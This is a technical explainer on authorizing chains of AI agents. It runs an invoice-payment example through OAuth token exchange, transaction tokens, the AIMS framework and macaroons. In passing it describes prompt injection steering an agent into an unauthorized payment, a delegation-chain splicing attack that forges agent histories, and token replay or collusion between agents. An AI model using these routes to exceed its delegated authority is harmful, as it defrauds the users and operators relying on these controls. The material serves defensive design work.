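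A token can also limit who may receive the authority next. Its `may_act` claim names a party that may become the actor, and S can refuse an exchange for anyone else. If B's token named `spiffe://books.example/agents/payer`, B could delegate to its payers but not to other programs. This works if all payers share an ID that S knows in advance, but not if each payer gets its own ID when it starts, because S issued B's token before that ID existed. The claim is optional, and it cannot cap what the next actor receives because it only identifies that actor.

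### The token that C would hold

If O's original token already names O as the actor, two exchanges produce this token for C:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.ana-co.example",
  "aud": "https://pay.ana-co.example",
  "sub": "ana@ana-co.example",
  "scope": "invoices:pay",
  "exp": 1796400600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://books.example/agents/payer",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://books.example/agents/bookkeeper",
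      "act": {
        "sub": "spiffe://ana-co.example/agents/orchestrator"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `exp` value is 16:10 UTC on 4 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. The outermost `act` claim identifies C, the actor now using the token. Earlier actors are nested inside it, with O, the earliest, at the deepest level.

Token exchange can therefore keep a record of the delegation chain, but the record is optional and P can do little with it. Jones and colleagues require P to base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and class earlier actors as "informational only". After Ana withdraws B's authority at 15:30, P could see in C's token that the authority came through B, but the standard would not let P refuse the payment for that reason.

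The nested claims hold identities but no limits, and an expiry time has no meaning inside them under the standard. P cannot see that O could spend €5,000 and B only €500. The RFC also doesn't require S to issue a scope no wider than that of the token it received. A(C) ⊆ A(B) holds only if S enforces it, and P has to rely on S to do so.

### Stating an amount and an invoice

The scope `invoices:pay` covers every invoice, whatever the amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes `files.read` for not specifying the purpose of the task, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients or the number of uses.

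Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, can express such limits. A client sends a list of JSON objects called `authorization_details`, and the server can put the approved list into the token. C's might contain:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "invoice_payment",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "identifier": "118",
  "payee": "Birch",
  "amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "420.00" }
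}]
```

Every object needs a `type`, which determines the other fields it may have. P can now compare the payment C requests with the invoice, payee and amount in the token. But OAuth has no general rule for deciding whether one such object grants less than another. S needs code specific to `invoice_payment` to work out that €420 for invoice 118 falls within €500 for Birch's invoices. The type's designer must also say whether €500 limits each payment or their total. If it limits the total, P or S must track the amount spent, since the token does not change when an agent spends money. The draft on Attenuating Authorization Tokens extends this format.

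Some limits are unknown when the user sets the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", where the amount depends on a balance the agent has not yet looked up. It proposes treating the user's written task as the authorization. Servers would allow only the calls needed to carry out the task faithfully, and no permission would remain afterwards. Ana's task does not need this because its amount is fixed, but a request to pay whatever Birch is still owed after a credit note would need it.

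### Transaction tokens inside one company

Once P accepts C's request, it may have to call a ledger, a fraud check and a gateway to the bank. If P forwards C's access token to each of them, a compromised ledger could reuse the token or change the amount before passing the request on. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a separate token for these internal calls.

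P would send C's access token and the details of the payment to a transaction token service, using token exchange. The service returns a signed JWT that normally lasts minutes or less. The main claims are:

- `txn`, a unique number for this transaction
- `sub`, the principal, here Ana
- `scope`, the purpose of the transaction, as narrow as possible
- `tctx`, details that must not change, such as invoice 118, Birch and €420
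- `aud`, the trust domain in which the token is valid
- `req_wl`, the workload that requested the token, here P

Each internal service checks the signature and passes the token on unchanged, so the bank gateway would detect a request from the ledger for €4,200. The token does not authenticate the service that sends it, and a thief could replay it until it expires. A service can block replays by storing the `txn` numbers it has received, but this is difficult if many copies of the service share no memory.

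Unlike RFC 8693, the draft forbids the transaction token service from granting a wider scope than that of the token it receives. If the service cannot determine that token's scope, it must reject the request. A service may replace one transaction token with another, but only with the same or narrower permissions. These limits do not apply to lifetime, so a transaction token may outlive the access token behind it. One that P obtained at 16:09 could still work after C's access token expired at 16:10.

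None of this helps with the steps from O to B and C, because they involve another company and a transaction token is valid in only one trust domain. By 23 November 2026, the IETF's OAuth working group had reached consensus on version 11 of the draft, dated 30 July, and the draft was waiting for a write-up before going to the IETF's steering group.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts transaction tokens to chains of agents. A new claim, `agentic_ctx`, records the current agent, the originating agent and the number of hops. Whenever one agent calls another, the transaction token service issues a replacement token with an updated `agentic_ctx`. The service can consult a registry to see which of its callers are agents. The proposal is an individual draft that no working group has adopted, and its May 2026 version was due to expire on 23 November.

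In Raut's draft, `act` always names the agent that obtained the original access token, even after other agents take over, whereas the outermost `act` in RFC 8693 names the agent acting now. A service that confused the two meanings would attribute the request to the wrong agent. McGuinness (2026) notes that OAuth has no consistent way to represent actors across its token types and proposes one in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

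### False chains

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, sent to the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026, describes how an honest server can sign a delegation chain that never existed. The server checks that the subject token and the actor token in an exchange are each valid, but RFC 8693 does not require it to check that they belong to the same task.

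An attacker who has taken over B and has a credential for N, an agent that makes large payments for a different customer, can send S B's token for Ana as the subject token and N's credential as the actor token. Both pass S's checks, so S issues a token that shows Ana's authority delegated through O and B to N. N has no connection to Ana, but P receives a valid signature from a server it trusts.

The harm depends on what other systems infer from the chain. B could already spend Ana's €500, and if its policy lets it delegate to anyone, it could have chosen N openly. The splice does more harm if P allows N larger payments than B, or if an investigator later blames N because its name is in the log. In one of the write-up's examples, an agent built to write radiology reports appears in an oncologist's chain and may gain access to cancer patients' records.

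The write-up rates the weakness critical for systems that rely on the chain, but it reports no attack. The 2025 Microsoft Entra ID flaw it cites had a related but different cause. A backend service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer organisation they came from. RFC 8693 already prohibits services from using earlier actors in access decisions, but the write-up argues that people will use the history in audits anyway, and that some policy engines check how many hops separate a request from a human. The point about audits is convincing, because a false log entry does harm even if P made its decision correctly.

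S could reduce the risk by enforcing `may_act`, though that checks only N's identity, not how B obtained N's credential. S could also require the recipient named in the subject token to match the agent in the actor token, but a legitimate agent could fail this check if the token names its shared ID while each copy authenticates under its own. Alternatively, each delegation could produce a signed record that P could check for itself. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) proposes such records because a service that receives only an `act` chain has no independent evidence of the earlier hops. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six sets of rules for preserving and checking a chain, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. Both proposals are still drafts.

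### The cost of asking a server each time

Every delegation requires a call to S. The chain from O to C takes two calls, and if B started forty payers, each with its own token, B would need forty. If each call took 50 milliseconds, the chain's two calls would add a tenth of a second, which hardly matters for a payment. The delay could matter for agents that delegate hundreds of small steps in sequence.

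An outage of S is more serious. Agents could keep using their existing tokens if P could check them without S, but B could not get a token for C. B would have to wait or share its own €500 token with C. Macaroons avoid this problem because their holders can narrow them offline.

S must also recognise B as a client and C as an actor, although both belong to another company. An administrator must arrange this for each partner. IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026) describes how S and an authorization server at B's company can pass identity and authorization between them. Anyone who takes control of S can issue a token with any subject, scope and chain.

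In return, S has an up-to-date record of who has delegated what. Once Ana withdraws B's authority, S can refuse B's next exchange, so B cannot get a token for any replacement for C.

### Withdrawing B's authority

Stopping C is harder because it already has its token. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling B's token at 15:30 therefore does not cancel C's unless S has kept its own record that C's token came from B's.

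Even with such a record, the change still has to reach P. OAuth's standard method is introspection, defined in RFC 7662. P sends C's token to S, and S reports whether it is still active and can include its claims, including the `act` chain. P can check on every request or reuse a recent response for a short time. Alternatively, S can issue tokens that expire quickly, so that C has to return to S for new ones.

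| P's check | Latest time C can pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a token valid until 16:10 | 16:10 | None |
| Expiry of five-minute tokens | 15:35 | Up to eight tokens for C between 15:30 and 16:10 |
| Introspection, reusing answers for one minute | 15:31 | At most one call to S a minute for each token |
| Introspection at every request | 15:30 | One call to S for each request |

These times assume that S treats C's authority as dependent on B's. With five-minute tokens, S must also check Ana's current grants at every renewal. OAuth clients use refresh tokens to obtain new access tokens. If S gave C a refresh token and renewed C's access without checking B's status, Ana's withdrawal would have no effect on C. Jones and colleagues expect servers not to issue refresh tokens when exchanging one temporary credential for another.

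For a payment, introspection at every request seems worth the extra call, because P makes few payments compared with how often agents read data, and a wrong payment is hard to reverse. P should refuse to pay if S is unreachable. Services that handle thousands of reads a second will more likely prefer short token lifetimes, or shared security signals that S could use to notify them of a withdrawal.

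### Letting a model choose the scopes

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows which scopes a task needs. In ordinary OAuth, the agent chooses which scopes to request, and the server receives no description of the task. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues at Cisco give the example of an agent whose user wants a list of search services. The agent also requests `subscription-list`, and the server grants it because the agent's general policy allows it.

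El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, propose giving the server the user's task. A trusted proxy between user and agent records the user's original words and attaches them to the agent's authorization request. The server then uses a language model to check whether each requested tool suits the task, and issues a token for only the tools that do.

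To test this, the researchers built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 public MCP servers with 352 tools in total. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote tasks that required one, two or three tools, 1,056 of each, without naming the tools. The researchers paired these tasks with correct and incorrect tool requests. Of the incorrect requests, 80% came from the same server as the correct tool and 20% from a different one. They also used tasks from Toucan, an existing dataset in which most tasks state more explicitly what the agent should do.

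The simpler of their two methods had a model describe the ideal tool for a task and compared that description numerically with those of the real tools. On single-tool ASTRA tasks it approved only 55% of the tools that tasks needed. The other method asked GPT-4o directly whether a tool was suitable:

| Tools per task | Needed tools approved, ASTRA | Approvals that were correct, ASTRA | Needed tools approved, Toucan | Approvals that were correct, Toucan |
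|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 93% | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 82% | 89% | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 57% | 81% | 86% | 80% |

An agent usually needs all its tools to finish a task, so the chance of failure rises with each tool it needs. On ASTRA's three-tool tasks, El Helou and colleagues report a false negative rate of 78% for whole tasks. This is close to the 81% expected from the single-tool approval rate of 0.57 if the three decisions were independent, since the chance of approving all three tools would be 0.57³, or 19%.

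Wrong approvals matter more for security. On the same tasks, 19% of approvals were for tools the task did not need. That share depends on how many wrong requests the researchers included, and they picked those at random, whereas an attacker would choose requests that looked plausible. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the ASTRA tasks, which may have made the judging easier. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models would probably score better, but the single-tool results are not a reliable guide to performance on longer tasks.

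The method would do little to protect Ana's payment even if it made no errors. It decides whether C may use the payment tool, which C needs. It does not check the amount or the invoice, so it would still let C use the tool if an email persuaded B to have invoice 119 paid. El Helou and colleagues also leave chains of agents to future work, because the user's original request would have to reach the server at every hop. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a later system, CAPMAS, that selects scopes by their meaning and then issues macaroons, which agents can narrow further.

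## The IETF's AIMS framework for AI agents

P can now receive an SVID that identifies C and an OAuth token that permits the payment, but neither SPIFFE nor OAuth sets out how an agent should combine the two. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) proposes a framework for this, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta.

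The IETF's record for Kasselman and colleagues' draft shows that the WIMSE working group has adopted AIMS, which continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Some descriptions still call it an individual draft, but that is out of date. Version 03, from July 2026, was the last under the old name. The adopted text is the group's starting point, and the group can still change any part of it.

### Agents as workloads

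Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until it reaches a stopping condition. B, for example, sends its model the task, a list of tools and the results so far. The model picks the next step, such as starting a payer for invoice 118. B's software carries out that step and sends back the result. Apart from the model, B is ordinary software, so it can have an identifier, a key and tokens like any other service.

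Lombardo argues in *Assembly Required* that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." He accepts that agents carry more risk than ordinary services, because they choose their tools while running and often cross company boundaries within one task. But he thinks the industry should combine existing standards and write small additions where they fall short. AIMS therefore defines no protocol or token format of its own.

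Some members of the working group question the draft's premise. According to IETF minutes of the July 2026 meeting, one participant opposed adopting the draft at that stage, saying it conflated definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret would count.

Yaron Sheffer, who works on one of the group's other drafts, raised a more practical problem in a June review, which Bu's *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth* (2026) quotes and answers. Workload identity suits programs that an organisation deploys and attests itself. If Ana's company rented O from a vendor, it might not be able to inspect O's process or control its identity. Version 03 does not address that case.

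### From identifier to authorization

Each layer of AIMS depends on the ones above it in this table:

| Layer | What AIMS uses | In the payment task |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One WIMSE identifier per agent, which may be a SPIFFE ID | `spiffe://books.example/agents/payer` |
| Credentials | Short-lived certificates, WITs or JWT SVIDs | C's WIT |
| Provisioning | SPIFFE or a similar system | SPIRE checks C's process and issues the WIT |
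| Authentication | Mutual TLS, proof tokens or HTTP message signatures | C proves to P that it holds its private key |
| Authorization | OAuth | S issues C a token for invoice 118 |
| Monitoring and remediation | Audit logs and security signals | S notifies P that Ana has withdrawn B's authority |

Policy and compliance apply to every layer, but AIMS leaves their content to each organisation.

AIMS connects its identity layers to OAuth at the point where the agent logs in to the authorization server. An OAuth client usually proves its identity with a stored secret, but under AIMS, O uses its short-lived workload credential, so nobody has to store a secret for it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity. Ana approves O's request in her browser, and S issues an access token with O in the `client_id` claim and Ana in `sub`. An agent acting for itself skips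 the approval and uses OAuth's client credentials grant.

AIMS does not explain when an agent needs both layers. Sheffer asked whether P could sometimes decide from C's workload identity alone, and proposed using WIMSE by itself for calls within one trust domain that involve no delegation, and adding OAuth when a request has to convey someone else's authority. Version 03 does not include this rule. At the July meeting, AIMS co-author Brian Campbell described a different division, with OAuth for traffic from outside a trust domain and WIMSE inside it. Ana's payment needs OAuth under either approach.

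### Binding an identity to a message

C's Workload Identity Token (WIT) contains its public key, but anyone who sees the token can copy it. C therefore sends a second token with each request, the Workload Proof Token (WPT), and signs it with the matching private key:

WPT = Sign(C's private key, {aud, exp, jti, wth}), where wth = H(WIT)

For a request at 15:20, the signed claims might be:

```json
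{
  "aud": "https://pay.ana-co.example",
  "exp": 1796397660,
  "jti": "c118-0001",
  "wth": "(hash of C's WIT)"
}
```

P can then check the request in four steps:

1. It verifies the WIT with the keys in the `books.example` trust bundle.
2. It takes C's public key from the WIT and verifies the WPT with it.
3. It hashes the WIT and compares the result with `wth`.
4. It checks that `aud` names P, that the time is before 15:21, and that it has not already received this `jti`.

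A thief who copies the WIT cannot make a new WPT. A thief who copies both can use the WPT only at P and only until 15:21, and P can reject it as a repeat. The WPT can also include hashes of other tokens, which would stop somebody from attaching a different authorization to C's WPT.

None of the four claims covers the request body, so the WPT would still verify if a proxy changed the bank account in C's message. WIMSE's other method, based on HTTP message signatures, requires C to sign a digest of the content along with the WIT and parts of the request, so P would detect the change. According to the IETF minutes, that draft also lets P copy a random number from C's request into its signed response, so that nobody can pass off the response to one payment as the response to another. For payments, the signature method looks like the better choice.

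These specifications, though called "existing standards", were still unfinished in July 2026. The group was working through final comments on the draft that defines the WIT. The proof token draft had made little progress since the previous meeting, but the goal was to finish it before November.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

Version 03 forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials or any others that its tools need. Sheffer requested this rule in his review because the model is the part of an agent most exposed to prompt injection, in which outside text, such as an email, contains instructions that the model follows.

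Under the rule, B's model might produce a request to start a payer for invoice 118 with a limit of €420. A separate program holds B's key and tokens, as in Karp's proposal, and authenticates and sends the request. Bu adds that this program should enforce a policy and be able to refuse the request.

Kasselman and colleagues' claim that the rule prevents the model from using credentials is true only in a narrow sense, because the model still chooses the calls that the other program authenticates.

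### Passing authority between two companies

In the token exchange described earlier, S issued all the tokens. If B's company runs its own authorization server, T, O needs a token from T to call B, and B needs one from S to reach P. Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth identity chaining for this. An agent exchanges its current token for a signed grant addressed to the other company's server, then redeems the grant there for an access token.

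| Step | Who presents what | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O presents its access token | S | A grant addressed to T |
| 2 | O presents that grant | T | An access token for calling B |
| 3 | O presents that access token with the task | B | B starts work |
| 4 | B presents the same token | T | A grant addressed to S |
| 5 | B presents the new grant | S | An access token for P |
| 6 | B presents its new token and C's credential | S | C's token for invoice 118 |

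The grant from step 4 can be used only at S, and P never has to evaluate anything that T signed. But S has to trust T, because when B redeems the grant in step 5, S relies on T's statement that B is acting for Ana. An attacker who controlled T could request €5,000 instead of €500, or name an employee who had never dealt with B's company. S can guard against both by recording what it sent out in step 1 and refusing to issue anything broader in step 5, though AIMS does not require this check.

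Scope is also uncertain when an agent uses a transaction token. AIMS lets a service exchange an access token for a transaction token, and later exchange the transaction token for a new access token. Sheffer called this circular and asked what keeps the final scope from growing, partly because, he said, transaction tokens have no standard scope claim. The July version of the transaction token draft does define one, but it describes the purpose of a transaction, and AIMS gives no rule for converting it back into permissions.

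Identity chaining can also reveal more about Ana than B needs. AIMS requires exchanges between domains to disclose only what the receiving server needs for its decision. T needs confirmation that a customer authorized the work, but probably not Ana's email address, so S could send T a pseudonym and match it to Ana when the grant returns.

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is a specialised version of this process. It applies when the agent has a recent proof of Ana's login, such as an OpenID Connect ID token, from an identity provider that every authorization server involved trusts. The agent exchanges the proof for a grant and redeems the grant at the target server, so Ana does not have to log in again. For example, O could use this grant to move between the online services Ana's company uses for expenses and for storing invoices if staff log in to both through the company's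 identity provider. The grant does not suit the step from O to B unless T also trusts that provider.

### Asking Ana during the task

P might require Ana's approval for any payment above €400. AIMS does not accept a click in an agent's own window as authorization, because a faulty agent could misreport it. The agent has to turn the confirmation into a grant from the authorization server. One way to do this is through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID protocol that would let the server send an approval request to Ana's phone.

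CIBA assumes the client knows in advance that it needs approval, but C may find out only when P refuses the payment. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and Lombardo describes a newer draft that reverses the order. P would issue a signed challenge for this payment, which C would relay to a client. The client would take the challenge to the authorization server, which would obtain Ana's approval and issue a token for that transaction alone.

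### Withdrawal through shared signals

With introspection, P queries S to check whether a token is still active. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework instead lets S notify P of events such as a revoked session, a disabled account or a change in risk.

When Ana withdraws B's authority at 15:30, S would send a signal to every subscribed service. On receiving it, P must stop using tokens and cached decisions that are no longer valid. If the signal takes two seconds to arrive and be processed, C loses access two seconds after 15:30. P does not have to call S for every payment.

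Subscribing to signals is optional under AIMS. If P has not subscribed, or the signal never arrives, C can pay until its token expires, so short token lifetimes are useful alongside signals.

The signal must also cover C, so S needs the record that links C's token to B's, which AIMS does not require S to keep. S must identify C's token or session in its message. S should also notify T, or B could keep obtaining grants from T, though S could still refuse to redeem them.

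Lombardo describes a companion proposal, Workload Identity Security Events, that would use the same system for workloads. It would let B's company announce that it no longer trusts C's credential, something SPIFFE has no standard way to do.

### What runs today

Kagenti, an open-source platform that Red Hat helps develop, runs agents on Kubernetes and combines several of these layers. SPIRE gives each agent an identity, and the Keycloak authorization server issues OAuth tokens. A proxy beside the agent checks the signature, issuer and intended recipient of each incoming token. Before a request leaves, the proxy exchanges that token for one addressed to the next service. The agent's code does not need to handle tokens, which helps keep them away from the model. These checks control which services an agent can reach on a user's behalf, but P must still enforce limits on the amount, such as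 whether C may pay €420 or €4,200.

Lombardo also points to OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, which let customers' programs log in with short-lived workload credentials instead of API keys. He calls this the AIMS model in real systems. But these logins cover only the identity half, because logging in to a platform does not convey a grant from Ana through O and B. According to the IETF minutes, the WIMSE chair remarked that the three implementations differ.

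Carleton's draft *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) covers agents that a platform hosts for many customers. Its August version presented the grant as a profile of AIMS. An outside service configures its authorization server once to trust the platform, and can then give tokens to new agents without registering each one. Campbell and three others had joined as authors by the November version. Pogorelec's *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since enabled beta support. The grant would save administrators work if B's company started forty payers, but the draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf and leaves access on a user's behalf to other mechanisms.

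### Combining standards or writing new ones

Two unrelated proposals, both named AAuth, take different approaches from AIMS. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that Dick Hardt's AAuth is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. Hardt's is a separate protocol in which each agent has its own signing key and doesn't need to register with a service beforehand. Rosenberg and White started with agents that people reach by telephone or text message, where OAuth's usual browser approval page is unavailable.

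The case for AIMS is strongest for companies that already run OAuth and workload identity. They can reuse their servers, and security researchers have spent years finding faults in these protocols. Researchers would have to repeat much of that work for a new protocol. A new protocol would, however, be a single design, whereas companies deploying AIMS have to make many specifications fit together. At a June meeting, recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Sheffer backed the work but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards". Version 03 still has no worked example showing which tokens move between which parties, although he and a participant who works on MCP had asked for detailed cases.

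OAuth is also changing. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of meetings in September at which the OAuth working group examined whether some of its long-standing assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. AIMS makes a convincing case for reusing identity standards, but for delegation it relies on OAuth, parts of which the working group is reconsidering.

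The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also favours building on existing standards. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply identity standards to agents. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells lists OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and MCP among the candidates. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST used them in an August post, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), which argues that identity systems have faced many of the same problems for decades and that existing standards are the right foundation for agents.

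NIST's position supports AIMS more on identity than on delegation between parties with no prior relationship. The proposed project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may include them. The project could cover B if the two companies have a contract, but not an agent from a company that P has never dealt with.

### Delegation questions that AIMS leaves open

AIMS tells agents to request only the permissions they need, but it does not require each grant in a chain to be narrower than the one before. It also does not cover how to turn a task in ordinary language into permissions. Ana's "pay Birch's invoices" has to be translated into specific limits (€500, one supplier and a deadline) before any of these mechanisms can enforce it. Sheffer wanted either a common way for companies to exchange policies or an explanation of why none is necessary, but version 03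 still treats policy as a local matter.

The required audit records have a similar gap. Each must include the authenticated agent, the user or system it acts for, the action and the decision. P could meet that requirement by recording C and Ana but not O or B. AIMS recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain, but it does not require this or specify how two companies should combine their logs.

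It is also unclear how to identify agents that other agents create. AIMS requires one unique identifier for each agent but doesn't specify whether forty copies of a payer are one agent or forty. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the difference between a piece of software and a running copy of it at a joint session in November. At the July meeting, a presentation of the PEDIGREE proposal had described sub-agents that use their orchestrator's credentials, so that every request appears to come from the orchestrator. Lombardo asked how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. They could if the orchestrator signs their requests or if they run in the same process as the orchestrator.

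*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing mechanisms assume one trust domain and few hops, and do not adequately constrain or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly. Identity chaining works across domains, which weakens the criticism about a single trust domain. The criticism about repeated delegation still holds, because P depends on S for the history behind C's token as much under identity chaining as under token exchange.

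## Macaroons: tokens that any holder can restrict

A macaroon is a token that B can narrow for C without contacting anyone, whereas under OAuth B has to ask an authorization server for a narrower token. The macaroon carries a list of caveats, which are conditions that must all hold when somebody uses the token. Any holder can add a caveat, but only someone with the issuing service's secret key can remove one.

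*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the format. Four of its six authors worked at Google. The paper compares macaroons with two older ways for B to give C limited access. B could forward C's requests to P, but then B has to stay running while C works, and P sees only B as the requester. B could instead ask a server to issue a new token, as in token exchange.

### A chain of keyed hashes

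P picks a random identifier, id, and a secret root key, K, which it keeps to itself. The first signature is the HMAC of the identifier under that key:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Birgisson and colleagues use the word "signature" although no public keys are involved. The key for each new caveat's signature is the signature before it:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

A macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in order and the latest signature only.

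Adding a caveat requires only the latest signature, which every holder has. Suppose C holds a macaroon with three caveats and wants to drop c₃. A macaroon with only c₁ and c₂ needs the signature s₂. C has only s₃, which is HMAC(s₂, c₃), and nobody can feasibly recover the key from an HMAC. C can't change c₃ or reorder the caveats for the same reason.

All this depends on C never seeing s₂. If C found B's macaroon in a shared log, it could use that one instead and ignore c₃.

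### The payment task as macaroons

Ana logs in to P and asks for a macaroon for O. P stores K and Ana's name under the identifier and adds the first caveat. O and B then add their own caveats.

| Holder | Caveat added for this holder | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| O | c₁: action is read or pay, amount ≤ €5,000, time before 18:00 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) |
| B | c₂: payee is Birch, amount ≤ €500, time before 17:00 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) |
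| C | c₃: action is pay, invoice is 118, amount ≤ €420, time before 16:10 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃) |

At 15:20, C asks P to pay Birch €420 for invoice 118 and sends its macaroon. P handles the request in four steps:

1. It looks up the identifier and finds K and Ana's name.
2. It computes s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ from K and the caveats it received, and compares the result with C's signature.
3. It checks each caveat against the request. €420 is within all three limits, 15:20 is before all three deadlines, and the action, payee and invoice match.
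4. It checks that Ana may still pay this invoice and that nobody has already paid it.

Birgisson and colleagues call macaroons credentials rather than capabilities because of checks like the last one. Holding a macaroon is necessary but may not be enough.

If C had changed €420 to €4,200 in c₃, the signatures would differ in step 2. If C had added a caveat allowing €9,000, it would have gained nothing, because the three lower limits would still apply. In terms of the sets of permitted actions,

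A(C) = A(B) ∩ {requests that satisfy c₃}

so A(C) ⊆ A(B) follows from the way P checks the token, with no need to rely on a server's policy.

For this to work, P has to check every caveat separately, as Thomas Ptacek of the cloud company Fly.io stresses in *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* (2024). If one caveat could switch off another, adding a caveat could expand what the token permits. P also has to reject any token with a caveat it doesn't understand. Because a macaroon permits whatever its caveats don't exclude, one with no caveats permits everything, so Ptacek advises services to reject it. For the same reason, an old macaroon can permit more when a service adds functions. If P started to offer refunds, an old macaroon limited only by amount would cover them too, unless P refused refunds by default.

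A caveat on the amount applies to one request at a time. B could make forty macaroons for forty payers, each allowing a €420 payment to Birch, and the payers could together spend €16,800. To hold O to €5,000 in total, P would have to keep a running sum for each identifier.

Adding a caveat took about 55 microseconds in Birgisson and colleagues' Python version, so making those forty macaroons would take about 2.2 milliseconds. Forty token exchanges at 50 milliseconds each would take two seconds. However, the holder of a macaroon can read everything in it. C can see that O may spend €5,000, which Ana's company might prefer to keep from B's company.

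### Third-party caveats and discharge macaroons

P can check all the caveats above using the request, its clock and its own records. Birgisson and colleagues call these first-party caveats. A third-party caveat requires proof from another service, and P doesn't need to know what that service checks.

Suppose Ana's company wants only programs from approved trust domains to use B's macaroon or anything derived from it. P has no trust bundle for `books.example`, but V, another service at Ana's company, keeps the bundles of all approved domains. O adds a third-party caveat after c₂. The caveat has two encrypted parts, which Ptacek calls the ticket and the challenge.

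1. O picks a random key, R. It encrypts R and the condition "the caller's trust domain is approved" under a key that it shares with V. This is the ticket, t.
2. O encrypts R a second time, under s₂. This is the challenge, v.
3. O adds t, v and V's address to the macaroon and computes a new signature, s′ = HMAC(s₂, v ‖ t). B receives s′ and never sees s₂.
4. B adds c₃ and passes the macaroon to C with the signature s_C = HMAC(s′, c₃).
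5. C connects to V, authenticates with its SVID and sends the ticket. V decrypts the ticket, reads the condition and checks C's SVID against the bundle for `books.example`.
6. V issues a discharge macaroon, with t as its identifier and R as its root key. V can add caveats of its own, such as an expiry time of 15:25. Call the final signature d.
7. C binds the discharge to its main macaroon by replacing d with H(d ‖ s_C), where H is a hash function. It sends both macaroons to P.
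8. P recomputes the main chain from K. That gives it s₂, with which it decrypts the challenge and obtains R. From R it recomputes d and then H(d ‖ s_C), compares the result with what C sent, and checks V's expiry time.

C can't forge a discharge because it can't decrypt either copy of R. O knows R and could forge one, but it already holds a macaroon without this caveat. The encryption must also let the receiver detect changes, because with some ciphers an attacker could otherwise alter the condition inside a ticket without knowing the key. Birgisson and colleagues credit this requirement to López-Alt (2013), who proved the security of several versions in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*.

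The binding in step 7 stops other agents from using C's discharge with their own macaroons. Suppose Z runs in an unapproved domain and holds its own macaroon derived from B's, with the same ticket but a €500 limit. Someone tricks C into sending its request to Z. If C had sent d itself, Z could present it with its own macaroon and spend €500. With the binding, Z receives only H(d ‖ s_C). To use its own macaroon, Z would need H(d ‖ s_Z), which it can't compute without d. Z could still replay C's two macaroons together, but only to pay invoice 118 and only until 15:25.

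Binding does not help if C cooperates with Z, because C has d and can give it to Z. The discharge proves that some program in an approved domain obtained it, but a different program may be presenting it. V can mostly fix this by adding a caveat that requires a signature from the key in C's SVID, so that C would have to sign every one of Z's requests. P can check the signature without a trust bundle because the public key is in the caveat.

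A third-party service can check almost anything, including whether a person agrees. Ptacek describes a bot in Slack, a workplace chat service, that issues discharges even though Fly.io's platform contains no code for Slack. With a similar bot, Ana could approve invoice 118 in a chat. The bot receives only the ticket, so either the ticket must contain the payment's details or the bot must add them to its discharge as caveats.

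### Whoever can verify can forge

Prakash's objection to HMAC applies to K, because anyone who holds it can issue a macaroon with any caveats or none. If another company ran an archive of Ana's invoices, the archive would have to hold K or ask P to check C's macaroon.

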